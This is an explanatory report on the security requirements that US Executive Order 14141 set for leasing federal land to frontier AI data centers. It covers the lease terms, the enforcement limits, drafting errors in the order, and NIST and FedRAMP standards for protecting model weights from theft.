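# Security requirements in the January 2025 US executive order on AI infrastructure on federal sites

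## What the order set out to do on federal land

Executive Order 14141 (the "January order") was a plan to put some of the largest American AI data centers on federal land and to write security conditions into the leases. President Joe Biden signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He directed the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy to find suitable sites and lease them to private companies. The companies would build and run the data centers at their own cost and have to protect the AI models developed there from theft and sabotage. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025.

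An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president the power he is using. Biden could therefore tell a department how to manage its land, but he could not create a new legal duty for every AI company, spend money that Congress had not appropriated, or stop his successor from revoking the order. Under the standard limits in the order's last section, agencies carry it out consistent with existing law and as far as appropriations allow, and nobody outside the government gains a right to enforce it in court. AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), classes the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The security conditions could apply to a company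 only after a department had put them into a call for proposals, a lease or a regulation.

### Frontier data centers and model weights

Section 3 of the order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines an "AI data center" as a data center used primarily for developing or operating AI. A "frontier AI data center" is one that could produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art, either in performance or in the amount of computing used to develop it. The definition sets no number of chips or megawatts, so the computing capacity needed to qualify rises as the field advances. A facility that could train such a model qualifies even if its owner uses the facility only to answer customers' queries.

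In *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (October 2024), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta cited reports that OpenAI trained its 2023 model GPT-4 on 25,000 specialized chips drawing about 30 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 25,000 households. They expected the largest clusters of 2030 to need close to a million chips and about five gigawatts. The White House's summary of the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, promised sites between these two scales, calling them "gigawatt-scale", although the order itself sets no minimum size.

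The order defines a model weight as a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine its outputs. Training uses large amounts of computing to adjust a very long list of these parameters until the outputs are good. Once training ends, the weights are, for most purposes, the model. They are also just data, and a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive.

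Powerful AI models are attractive to thieves because, as Fist and Datta point out, training one takes enormous capital and energy, while running a stolen copy takes a relatively modest investment. The thief still needs chips, but far fewer than the developer needed. The theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original, and the thief can use the model without any monitoring or usage limits the developer applies to paying customers. Fist and Datta expected the most capable models to become priority targets for "cyber-capable nations like China".

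The order calls defenses against this "lab-security measures", which it defines as steps to detect, prevent or mitigate threats to a data center's operation, threats to the integrity of the information and other assets stored in it, or threats of unauthorized access to them. The definition therefore covers sabotage as well as theft. The word "lab" is a little misleading, since the definition refers to the data center and not to the offices where a company's researchers work.

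### Why the government offered land

Officials were worried about a shortage of electricity. Fist and Datta estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 gigawatts of additional power by 2030, while American generation was forecast to grow by only 30 gigawatts, much of it unsuitable for machines that run around the clock. The estimate is uncertain, since their various methods put the growth in AI's demand at anywhere from 60% to 330% of the growth in American supply. But permitting and building a new transmission line took about ten years, and companies had begun to look abroad. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to build data centers in that region.

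Ben Della Rocca, who led the drafting of the order as a director at the National Security Council, explained the reason for using federal land in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview he gave after leaving government. A developer on Defense or Energy Department land bypasses many of the state and local land-use permits that usually slow such projects, but needs extra federal permits. Fist said in the same interview that the main federal hurdle is the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies automatically to building on federal land and requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. The order directed the Defense Department to study the effects of AI data centers in general, so that the review of each site could build on that work, and set agencies the goal of issuing all construction permits by the end of 2025. Fist and Datta thought the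 order still lacked a comprehensive plan for faster permitting, and they wanted Trump to use emergency production powers under the Defense Production Act.

*Special Compute Zones*, a later report by Fist and Datta for the Institute for Progress, published in early 2025, puts the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. The electricity to run the chip costs about 5% of that. At those prices, a developer cares much less about what power costs than about when it arrives, because the chips lose value quickly whether or not they are running. If building on federal land could bring a site into service a year earlier, the government had something valuable to bargain with.

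As a landlord, the federal government could also refuse to sign a lease until the developer accepted its security terms. Imposing such terms on privately owned sites would have taken new law, because in January 2025 no general federal statute required American AI developers to protect their model weights to any particular standard. The government had long attached similar conditions to funding. *Special Compute Zones* gives the example of the Smart Grid Investment Grants of 2009, whose recipients had to adopt cybersecurity plans. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, applicants had to show how they would protect manufacturing processes and research data, and the Commerce Department can take back funds from those who break their commitments.

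The January order offered no such subsidy. Developers were to build "all at private expense", in the White House's words, which limited how much the departments could ask of them. A company that found the security terms too burdensome could give up the federal site and build on private land without them. Developers therefore had reason to accept the terms only while the time they saved was worth more than the expense of complying, and the terms bound only those who signed. The departments' legal powers also limited what they could require. Each secretary first had to determine whether a site was available and whether the law allowed the department to lease it for this purpose, and the lease terms applied only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities".

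### The plan in outline

Biden asked the secretaries of defense and energy to each identify at least three sites, "if possible". They were to favor land near high-voltage transmission lines and fast telecommunications networks, with few restrictions on its use and no competing national-security purpose. Companies would then submit competing proposals, and the winners could apply for leases.

The government would keep the land, and the companies could own what they built on it. One company could own a facility, another operate it, and a third train models there, so a single site might house several firms with different duties and access. The companies would pay all the costs: construction, new power supply and transmission, the agencies' environmental reviews, decommissioning, and fair market value for the land.

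Leases were to set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and operating at full capacity by 31 December 2027. The targets were subject to permits and other legal requirements, and the order set no penalty for missing them. They were still tight because the data centers had to run on clean power. Della Rocca himself found it hard to see nuclear energy contributing before the 2030s. The order also allowed natural gas with carbon capture, but Fist said nobody could deploy the technology in time.

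### Security as a guiding principle

Section 2 of the order lists five principles for agencies to follow. The first, in section 2(a), states that AI infrastructure should advance national security and American leadership in AI, and that this will require safeguards for the "cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" of the laboratories where powerful AI is developed, stored and used. It adds that the government will need to do further work to evaluate the risks of future models. Agencies had to adhere to the principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which gave officials a reason to write strong security terms but left them wide discretion over how strong to make them.

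Section 2(a) also refers to National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden had issued on 24 October 2024. The memorandum's long title covers American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national-security objectives, and the technology's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". The order cites it for the government's own development and use of AI in national-security missions. The sentence on laboratory security follows without a citation, so the order does not explicitly present that principle as an application of the memorandum. The memorandum comes up again in the lease terms, which required lessees to commit, as appropriate and within procurement law, to giving the government access to their models for national-security work on terms no worse than market rates. The government thus expected to be a customer for models trained on its land, which gave it its own interest in protecting them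 from theft and tampering.

### Where the idea of the exchange came from

The idea of offering federal land in exchange for security developed in think-tank papers during 2024, though no single paper set out all of it. The Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024), the June overview of the series to which Fist and Datta contributed, set three goals: build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, develop new energy technologies to power it, and speed up work on security technology to protect AI companies' intellectual property. It raised the question of whether incentives, regulations and research funding were in place to make private companies build securely, but did not propose leasing federal land to them.

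Fist and Datta's October report called for government action and public-private coordination to secure data centers, leaving the detailed policy plan to a later installment. It argued that private companies generally lack the expertise to hold off the most sophisticated attackers, and that many also lack the incentive. Good security is expensive, and a firm that pays for it falls behind rivals that do not, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public rather than the firm.

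In *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure*, a memo published on 17 December 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation proposed competitive leasing of federal land for AI data centers, with performance-based incentives to steer developers toward public goals. It also argued that security protocols at these sites must be stricter than at conventional data centers. The order Biden signed four weeks later is close to this proposal, but the memo probably appeared too late to be the origin of a 21-page order. It is better evidence that the idea was in circulation than that the drafters took it from the memo.

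After the order was signed, Fist and Datta made the bargain explicit in *Special Compute Zones*. They urged the government to link help with energy and permits to security requirements, so that investing in strong security would become "a sensible commercial decision". The January order, they wrote, was "ostensibly designed on this premise", but its initial security requirements would not adequately protect strategically important American AI technology from adversaries. They wanted the builders, operators and users of new data centers to defend against the most sophisticated attackers, with help from the intelligence agencies.

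### The other conditions

Lessees would also have had to procure enough new clean generation to match their data center's electricity use hour by hour, buy or help qualify American-made chips, and draw up plans to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups and small firms. When choosing among bidders, the departments were to consider labor standards such as prevailing wages and union agreements, effects on the health and environment of nearby communities, and whether a project would raise other people's electricity or water bills.

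The clean-power rule drew the clearest objections. In *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation asked the new administration to replace the order with a similar one without the clean-energy and carbon-capture requirements. Fist and Datta also objected to the rule but asked for stronger security, so opposing the energy terms did not necessarily mean opposing the security terms. Timing was a problem for both sets of terms. On the day of the signing, Axios noted in *White House unveils AI data center executive order* (2025) that a meaningful part of the order depended on studies and agency actions due after Trump took office, and that he might not prioritize clean energy. The security conditions also depended on agencies that would answer to Trump from 20 January.

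## How the security conditions would have reached a company

A company bidding for federal land would have encountered the January order's security conditions at four points: in its proposal, in the departments' choice among proposals, in the lease, and in regulations that carried penalties. At the first two points, officials could have asked about a company's security plans and favored bidders with better ones, but only the lease and the regulations could have bound the company to particular safeguards.

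### From proposal to regulation

Section 4(e) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) required the two departments to ask each applicant for a plan proposing lab-security measures, including rules for admitting people and materials. The plan only had to cover measures that "could be associated with" running the data center, so applicants had to describe safeguards but not commit to them. They also had to describe the frontier training they intended to do on the site, which would have let officials weigh the proposed security against the value of the models.

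Section 4(g)(iv) made security one of sixteen criteria for choosing winners. Officials were to consider both the proposed measures and the applicant's ability to carry them out. Biden didn't specify how much each criterion should count or set a minimum score, so a bidder with excellent financing and a mediocre security plan could have beaten one with the reverse. Some of the other criteria conflicted with security. Officials were to consider plans for commercializing or deploying intellectual property from the site, "including AI model weights", and running weights in more places gives thieves more places to steal them from. But the last criterion let officials consider any other national-security factor they thought appropriate, so they could have rejected a bidder on security grounds alone.

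Winning the competition only allowed a company to apply for a lease, under a framework that each department had to write. Section 4(h) lists ten subjects for the lease or contract terms. Clause 4(h)(iv) required adherence to cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that the Commerce Department would identify, and neighboring clauses dealt with model testing, investors and national-security work. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, described the terms as "contractual obligations" that the departments would impose on developers. The order did not require the departments to copy a winner's own security plan into its lease. If they left it out, the government might have had no way to enforce the promises with which the company had won the competition.

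Section 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue the hardware regulations, which were to prescribe "heightened safeguards" for computing hardware on Defense Department sites with frontier AI infrastructure. They had to include appropriate standards from FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for cloud services, along with "appropriate penalties". The secretary had to review the regulations at least once a year. The Secretary of Energy was to impose substantively the same requirements on Energy Department sites, as far as the law allowed. A department can normally tighten a regulation, unlike a lease term, without negotiating with each lessee.

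### One bidder's calendar

Suppose a company, Alder, had wanted to build a frontier data center on an Army base. The departments were to identify possible sites by 28 February 2025 and open the competition by 31 March, when they would publish each available site's coordinates and technical characteristics. The competition had to close within 30 days, so if the departments opened it on the last permitted day, Alder would have had until 30 April to choose a site and submit plans for financing, construction, decommissioning, labor, AI training and security. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), an alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn dated the day after the signing, suggested that developers start compiling the material as soon as the government announced sites, because time would be so short.

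Alder would probably have written its security plan without knowing which standards it would later have to meet. Biden set no deadline for the Commerce Department to identify them, and the lease frameworks were not due until 30 June, which was also the deadline for announcing winners. Overestimating the standards could have made Alder's project more expensive, and underestimating them could have weakened its bid. But the order set no penalty for winners that declined to sign, so Alder could have read the terms in July and withdrawn.

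The order also set no date for signing the lease, but its target for starting construction was 1 January 2026. That left six months for the lease, the environmental review and the permits, though Gibson Dunn noted that projects of this kind often take years to permit. A department keen to meet the target would have been in a weak position to argue with Alder over expensive safeguards. It could have turned to another bidder, but that would have taken more time.

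The hardware regulations were due on 14 January 2026, thirteen days after the target for breaking ground, so Alder might have designed its building before seeing them. It would probably have installed few chips by then, since the target for full-capacity operation was 31 December 2027, but moving walls, cable routes and guarded entrances gets expensive once construction has started. Alder could also have argued that rules issued after it signed the lease did not bind it, unless the lease required it to follow later regulations. Such a clause is easy to write, and the annual reviews were a good reason to include one, but the order's ten required subjects do not include it.

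### How much discretion officials had

The order qualified the security conditions at every stage. The departments were to ask for a security plan, and to count security among the criteria, to the extent the two secretaries agreed that doing so would promote "national defense, national security, or the public interest". A secretary therefore needed a reason to put the security plan into a solicitation, and if either secretary disagreed, it could be left out, as could the security criterion. The secretaries had to require the lease terms, however, as far as this was consistent with their legal powers and the same three interests, so they needed a reason to omit the standards clause from a lease. Both provisions also include the phrase "as appropriate", which makes the difference somewhat less clear.

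Early summaries for business readers made the security conditions sound firmer than they were. Inside Energy & Environment's *Biden Administration Releases Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* (2025), by lawyers at Covington, said that solicitations "will require applicants to submit" security plans. Gibson Dunn likewise wrote that the secretaries "must require" them. Both were reasonable summaries of what Biden wanted, but a company relying on those statements would have underestimated how much was negotiable.

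The qualifiers resemble the language of the statutes under which the departments lease land, and they probably came from there rather than from a wish to give officials an escape. Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets a military secretary lease property on terms that the secretary considers "will promote the national defense" or be in the public interest. Section 7256 of Title 42 lets the Secretary of Energy lease certain property on terms that the secretary considers appropriate to promote "national security or the public interest". The order names neither statute, but a drafter who wanted to keep the lease terms within existing powers would naturally have used this language.

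Neither statute looks like an obstacle to strong security terms. Their tighter limits concern the land and the length of the lease:

- Under section 2667, the military must not need the property for the time being, and a lease may run for more than five years only if the secretary determines that a longer one serves national defense or the public interest.
- The specific leasing power in section 7256(c) covers acquired property at Energy Department facilities due for closure or reconfiguration. The initial term may not exceed ten years, though the secretary can include an option to renew for longer. The department also has a broader power to sign leases that carry out its functions, subject to appropriations.

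Both statutes also address physical protection. A lease under section 2667 must let the lessee build to commercial standards in a way that provides "force protection safeguards" suited to the activity and the location. The Energy Department can accept services that protect the leased property as part of the rent. The January order asked lessees to pay fair market value but also told the departments to count in-kind payments, so a lessee could have offset the cost of some safeguards against its rent.

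The larger discretion lay in deciding what national security required. A secretary could hardly have claimed that protecting model weights was against the public interest, but could much more easily have claimed that a particular standard would delay a data center by a year and so harm American leadership in AI, which the order's first principle puts next to national security. A stricter secretary could have used the same leasing powers to demand more than the order listed, so a lease's security terms could have been demanding or nominal depending on who was in office.

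Defense and Energy had less control over the content of the standards. The Commerce Department was to identify them through NIST and its AI Safety Institute, after consulting the two secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence. If Commerce had not identified any standards by the time Alder was ready to sign, the leasing department would have had to delay the lease, choose standards itself, or bind Alder to whatever Commerce produced later, which a company's lawyers would have resisted.

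### The reference to section 4(g)(iv)

Section 4(i) directs the Secretary of Defense to write hardware regulations "as needed to implement or build upon" the objectives of section 4(g)(iv) or the requirements established under it. But 4(g)(iv) is the selection criterion for bidders' proposed security measures, and it establishes no requirements for a lessee. The drafters almost certainly meant to cite the standards clause, 4(h)(iv), which does establish them.

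A similar slip appears in the clause on costs. Section 4(h)(iii) requires lessees to pay for clean power procured "in accordance with subsection (g)(ii)", but that subsection is about the quality of AI training. The clean-power rule is in (h)(ii). Gibson Dunn took the reference literally and inserted "AI training operations" in brackets when quoting the clause, which makes the sentence nonsensical. Both references appear the same way in the Federal Register and the government's compilation of presidential documents, so the errors aren't confined to one edition. Most likely, the lease terms were once subsection (g) and the drafters missed some references when they relettered the subsections.

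Read literally, the order still required the secretary to issue regulations, because 4(g)(iv) has an evident objective, security at the site, that regulations could build on. FedRAMP High and the penalties would also have stayed, since 4(i) requires them separately. But the regulations would no longer have been tied to the Commerce Department's standards. They would have started from whatever safeguards bidders had proposed, and a secretary who wanted light rules could have called additional safeguards unnecessary. The mistake would probably not have given a company much of a defense in court, where the question would have been whether a statute authorized the regulation. If Biden had stayed in office, he could have fixed the mistake with a one-line amendment.

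### Copies, tenants and sites that only run models

Suppose Alder trains a model on the Army base and then copies the weights to its own data center in another state. The standards clause covers property, including weights, "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site". Read literally, the duty to protect the weights still applies to the copy, because they were developed on the base. The word "developed" would add little if the clause were meant only for property currently on the base, because "used" and "stored" already cover that. The opposing argument is that this part of the order is about federal sites, and a landlord does not normally regulate a tenant's other buildings. A well-drafted lease would have settled the question and given the government some way to check the second site. The hardware regulations would not have applied at the second site, since they applied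 to equipment on Defense Department sites.

The same words also create a problem for models trained elsewhere. If Alder trained a model privately and brought a copy onto the base to serve customers, the weights would be "used" at the site, and the standards would apply to them. It is much less clear whether the standards would also apply to the original at Alder's headquarters. A broad reading would have brought most of the company's systems under the lease, and Alder might have responded by keeping its best models off federal land.

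It is harder to see how the conditions would have applied to a tenant. Suppose Alder rents computing power to a start-up, Birch, which trains a model on the base but signs nothing with the government. The order defines "non-Federal parties" as private companies that enter into a contract with one of the two departments "pursuant to section 4(g)". That reference is a little odd, since 4(g) covers choosing winners and 4(h) covers the leases, but Birch is not a non-Federal party on either reading. The standards clause, however, does not use that term. It requires adherence to standards for property at the site without naming the company that must adhere, so it covers Birch's weights. In practice Alder would have been answerable for them, and would have had to put matching security terms into its contract with Birch.

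Such arrangements were clearly expected, since the order let several companies share a site and called for lessees to plan for start-ups to use spare computing power. Those plans were to offer nondiscriminatory terms and low barriers to entry, which seems hard to reconcile with strict security. Each new customer gives more people access to the system, and screening them properly is a barrier to entry.

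A site that only runs finished models would generally have been covered, because the standards clause applies to weights "used" or "stored" there. Some data centers might have chips good enough to run a leading model but too few, or too poorly connected, to train one. They would have fallen outside the "frontier" definition, so their owners would have escaped the terms that apply only to frontier data centers, such as the agreement on model testing. The standards clause would still have applied, because it isn't limited to frontier data centers. Because the definition tracks the state of the art, a data center that qualified in 2027 might also have stopped qualifying some years later, while still holding weights worth stealing. The departments could have avoided this by fixing the facility's status in the lease.

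### Who could have enforced the terms

Section 11(c) denies outsiders any right to enforce the order, so a resident near the base could not have used it to sue the Army for leaving the standards clause out of Alder's lease, and a rival could not have used the order to sue Alder for ignoring it. Rights under other laws would have survived, but under the order itself, only the president and his staff could have made a reluctant department insist on security.

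Once Alder had signed, the department could have enforced the security conditions through the lease. A landlord can usually demand that a tenant fix a breach, sue for damages, ask a court for an order, or end the tenancy. The order prescribes none of these remedies, and its list of lease terms includes neither a right to inspect security nor a duty to report a break-in, though the departments could have added both. Without them, a department might have learned of a breach only after a theft, if at all. Unless the lease fixed a sum in advance, damages would also have been hard to claim, because the government loses no rent when someone copies its tenant's weights.

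Section 2667 provides a stronger remedy for military land. A lease must let the secretary revoke it at any time, unless the secretary determines that omitting this power would promote national defense or be in the public interest. Alder would have pressed hard for that exception. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $45,000 per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips costs $4.5 billion, and few lenders would finance it on land that the government could take back at will. Even with the power in the lease, a secretary would have hesitated to close a facility whose models the government wanted to use, so the threat of revocation would have been credible mainly against gross or repeated breaches.

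The penalties in section 4(i) might have provided a sanction between a warning letter and eviction, but they had to be "consistent with applicable authorities", and the order doesn't identify any. Two statutes might have supplied that authority. Section 2672 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense issue rules to protect property under the department's jurisdiction, custody or control. Violators face a fine, up to 30 days in prison, or both. Section 797 of Title 50 makes it a misdemeanor to willfully violate a defense property security regulation, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

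Both statutes are better suited to punishing a trespasser on a base than a company that neglects server security. The Army would still own the land under Alder's data center, but Alder would own the servers, which might not count as property under the department's jurisdiction or custody. Section 797 also covers rules against "destruction, loss, or injury", which might not include copying model weights, since the original stays intact. The Energy Department would have needed a separate legal basis. Its general rulemaking power in section 7254 of Title 42 extends to "procedural and administrative" rules and sets no penalties, so unless the department found another power, it would have had to write the hardware requirements into its leases and enforce them as a landlord.

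## Standards for protecting model weights, computer systems and hardware

The January order named only one security baseline, FedRAMP High, and only for computing hardware. For everything else, Biden left the Commerce Department to choose from existing guidance. NIST, the department's standards agency, had plenty, but most of it was for ordinary software companies and government offices, and only one of the likely candidates explicitly addressed model weights.

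### What the standards clause protects

As printed in the Federal Register, the standards clause covers "facilities, equipment, devices, systems, data, and other property", including model weights. This list seems to cover everything valuable in a data center. At Alder's site it would have included the building, the chips and network switches, the training data and software, and both the finished and unfinished weights. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. A late checkpoint can be worth nearly as much to a thief as the final model.

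The clause also applies to property used "in the course of work performed on the site", so it extends slightly beyond the site itself. Suppose an Alder engineer in San Francisco uses her laptop to manage a training run on the base. The laptop arguably counts, since the run is work performed on the site, but Alder's lawyers could have replied that work happens where the worker is. The broad reading makes more sense for security, because an attacker who takes over her laptop may never need to go near the base, but a lease would have had to state it explicitly.

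The standards had to cover cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which means protecting against network attacks, components or software tampered with before delivery, and intruders. The clause doesn't say how capable an attacker the standards should stop. It left the officials choosing them to decide, for example, whether physical security should keep out a burglar or a foreign intelligence service. RAND, a think tank, had published a scale of security levels for model weights in 2024, ranked by the strength of the attacker, but the order doesn't refer to it or set an equivalent.

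Those officials worked at NIST and its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Trump administration later renamed, and had to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The arrangement made sense, because NIST has experience writing standards and the intelligence agencies know who is trying to steal American technology. But the consulted agencies had no veto, so Commerce could have gone ahead with the standards even if intelligence officials thought them too weak.

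Commerce was to identify "available" standards, which suggests choosing from existing ones rather than writing new ones, probably to save time. Alder's target for breaking ground was less than a year away, and NIST had needed about nine months to write an AI supplement to its software guidance. But NIST had no standard written for a frontier training cluster, so the existing ones matched only loosely.

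The chosen standards "should reflect and incorporate" the guidance NIST had developed under Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, on the nation's cybersecurity, and the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden's broad order on AI. In another small, harmless drafting mistake, the standards clause dates the AI order to 1 November 2023, although section 2 of the January order gives the correct date, 30 October.

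Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the U.S. Code. The January order stayed in force for another six months, and it still referred to guidance that NIST had developed under the revoked order. Commerce could still have selected that guidance, but an official who wanted to leave out the AI-specific parts would have had a ready excuse.

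### What NIST had on the shelf

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a list of practices for companies that write software, was an obvious candidate. NIST released it in February 2022, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, and it has supported the government's work under Executive Order 14028. Under the framework, Alder would have had to assign clear security responsibilities, keep its development systems separate from one another, restrict access to its code, record where each software component came from, have someone other than the designer review each design, and fix flaws as they were discovered.

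That would have helped protect the software that runs a training job, and an attacker who can alter this software can probably reach the weights too. But the framework doesn't address the weights directly. Its task on secure storage covers source code, executable code and configuration files, but not weights.

NIST filled the gap in July 2024 with an AI profile, a supplement that adapts the framework to one field. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, went through the framework task by task and added advice for AI developers. They also wrote a new high-priority task: to protect all model weights from unauthorized access and modification. Under this task and the one on secure storage, they recommend that developers:

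- keep weights apart from training data, and keep reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, apart from both;
- give staff only indirect access to weights, for example through software that runs the model without letting anyone open the file, and consider preventing all human access;
- watch continuously for leaks and tampering;
- add safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, or an air gap.

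If Alder had done all of this, an employee acting alone would have found it very hard to steal a model. The profile also covers sabotage. Booth and colleagues advise developers to check training data for signs of poisoning (malicious examples planted to change how the model behaves) and to test other companies' models before using them.

However, the profile has a serious weakness as a lease term, because organizations can leave out items that don't suit them, and some items only advise them to "consider" a measure. Booth and colleagues describe it as "not a checklist" but a starting point, which organizations should adapt to their own risks, costs and circumstances. A lease can make voluntary guidance compulsory, but Alder might have complied with this document by doing little more than writing down why it had decided against an air gap. Commerce would have had to choose the important recommendations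 and require each of them. That isn't difficult, and it was probably the best option available in January 2025.

The profile also covers only development. Booth and colleagues put the deployment and operation of AI systems out of scope, but the standards clause covers weights "used" at the site. A successful model may answer customers' queries for far longer than it was trained, and the servers that do this need some connection to the outside world. Alder could have followed the profile closely during training and then had no NIST advice specific to weights once it loaded them onto its customer-facing servers.

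The profile is more helpful than the order on tenants. It notes that one organization may produce a model and another may host it, and suggests an agreement that states who is responsible for each task and how each organization will show it has done its part. Such an agreement between Alder and the start-up Birch would have settled many of the questions the order leaves open.

A separate 2022 NIST guide covered cybersecurity risks in the supply chain. Under it, Alder would have identified the suppliers it depended on most, assessed them, put security terms in their contracts and kept checking on them. The guide doesn't single out weights, but it could protect them indirectly. For example, a network card with malicious firmware, the low-level software built into a device, could copy whatever passes through it, including weights. Finding out who made every part of a cluster with 100,000 chips,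 along with its networking, power and cooling equipment, would be a large job. Because the guide describes a process, a company could follow it and still buy a compromised part.

NIST's general control catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, is much broader, listing safeguards for almost any information system, from door locks to disaster recovery. The fifth revision dates from 2020, before either of the executive orders that the clause mentions, so it wasn't strictly guidance developed under them. But it was "available", and Commerce could hardly have ignored it, because FedRAMP takes its controls from the catalogue.

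The catalogue's controls apply to weights as they do to any other information. One control would have required Alder to record where specified information is, which machines store and process it, and who has access to those machines. This would have been valuable for weights, since a developer that saves checkpoints every few hours could easily lose track of some. But the catalogue has no rule that a checkpoint deserves more protection than a payroll file. Somebody has to decide how much protection weights need before the controls do much good, and the lease was the most natural place to do that.

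### AISI's further tasks

The clause also gave AISI the longer-term job of writing security guidelines for "frontier AI training and operation". The word "operation" is important because the AI profile leaves it out. AISI could have explained how to serve a model to the public without exposing its weights, or how to let hundreds of researchers experiment on a model that none of them can copy.

The lease would have required Alder to follow the standards that Commerce identified, so AISI's new guidelines would have bound Alder only if Commerce had added them to that list.

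As part of the same work, AISI was to "comprehensively evaluate the security implications" of publicly available models that it considered globally significant. The order doesn't explain why this task appears in a clause about guarding data centers. The most likely reason is that public models help to show what a thief would gain. Stealing Alder's weights is a very quick way to catch up if the best public models are years behind, but strict protection for those weights achieves less if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good.

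The order doesn't limit these evaluations to American models or define "publicly available". The phrase could mean only models whose weights anyone can download, or it could also include models the public can use only through a company's website. Weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft, so AISI would mainly have assessed how those models could be misused. Such assessments are useful, but they would have given Alder little help in running a secure site.

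Although the order contains many other deadlines, Biden set none for the guidelines or the evaluations. Trump ended the instruction to produce them when he revoked the order in July 2025.

### The hardware regulations

The standards clause already covered computing hardware as "equipment" and "devices", and the hardware regulations were to add "heightened safeguards". The order doesn't specify the baseline for these safeguards, but it was presumably the lease standards, despite the mistaken reference to section 4(g)(iv).

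Hardware merits separate attention because a chip has to hold at least part of a model's weights in memory while running it. Someone who can tamper with the machine may be able to read them there, however well the company protects its stored files. Tampering can also happen at a factory or in a warehouse, before the machine reaches the lessee, so a requirement to check hardware on arrival would have been a natural part of the regulations.

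The regulations had a surprisingly wide scope. They were to cover computing hardware on "any sites" with frontier AI infrastructure that the Defense Department managed, and the order's definition of AI infrastructure includes power plants and transmission lines. The computers that control Alder's power plant would therefore have been covered, which is sensible because an attacker who shuts down the plant also stops the training. Read literally, the regulations could also have covered the Army's own office computers, if "site" meant the whole base. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that, and the secretary could have limited the rules to what was "needed".

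The secretary had to consult the secretaries of commerce, energy and homeland security, the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser, a longer list than for the lease standards. The same officials had to take part in the annual review. The Energy Department's matching requirements were slightly narrower because they were to apply only "with respect to frontier AI infrastructure" on its sites. They would probably not have covered an unrelated laboratory computer near an Energy Department data center.

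The regulations had to "include" requirements to conform with "appropriate" standards from FedRAMP High. This wording let the secretary choose among those standards or go beyond them.

### What FedRAMP High requires

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, gives agencies a common way to judge the security of cloud services. A provider puts a list of controls in place, an independent assessor checks them, and agencies can then rely on the results. The list is longer for services where a breach could do more harm. Schellman, a firm that assesses such services, says the High level is for services where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be catastrophic.

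When Biden signed the order, the list in force was from May 2023. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gives 410 controls for the High baseline, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. The High controls fall into 18 groups, and 50 of the controls are about access control, according to ATO Pathways' *FedRAMP Rev 5 High Baseline*. Most controls are short instructions from NIST's catalogue, often with blanks to fill in. The control on penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, has blanks for how often to test and which systems.

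For physical access, Alder would have had to check each person's authorization at the door, keep records of entry, escort visitors, and control access to the machines separately from access to the building. The guards already at an Army base's gate would not know which of Alder's electricians may enter which hall.

FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* calls for logs from every system and network component that can produce them, as well as "irrefutable evidence" of who added, changed, deleted, sent or received data. If a copy of the weights had left Alder's site, investigators should have been able to identify the account that sent it. The theft would have been hard to spot from access logs alone, because chips read the weights constantly during normal training, so movement of the weights out of the cluster is a much better warning sign.

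Encryption protects data in storage and as it moves across networks, so someone who steals a drive from a server can't read it without the key. Encryption does much less against an attacker who already controls the running machine. The chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and the attacker can read them then unless the hardware has special protections.

Boundary protection is probably the most useful of these controls for weights. The provider has to monitor and control traffic at the edge of its system and at important points inside, and connect to outside networks only through managed gateways. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights out of the site in under three minutes. If the gateway limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than two weeks, long enough that someone might notice. FedRAMP High doesn't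 set such a limit, so Alder or the department would have had to add one.

A few other FedRAMP controls suit the hardware regulations well. Login methods must resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, and every user must use a separate device as part of the login. Another control blocks the installation of specified software and firmware until the provider has verified its digital signature or done an equivalent check, which would have made it harder to slip altered firmware into a server. Providers must also keep an inventory of every component in the system.

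### A cloud baseline in a training cluster

FedRAMP High is a reasonable starting point for a training cluster. It covers most of the basics, trained assessors know how to check it, and large cloud companies had experience meeting it. A department that wrote its own hardware rules from scratch would probably have taken longer and left out things that FedRAMP includes. But FedRAMP exists to protect government data, and Alder's most valuable possession would have been its own data.

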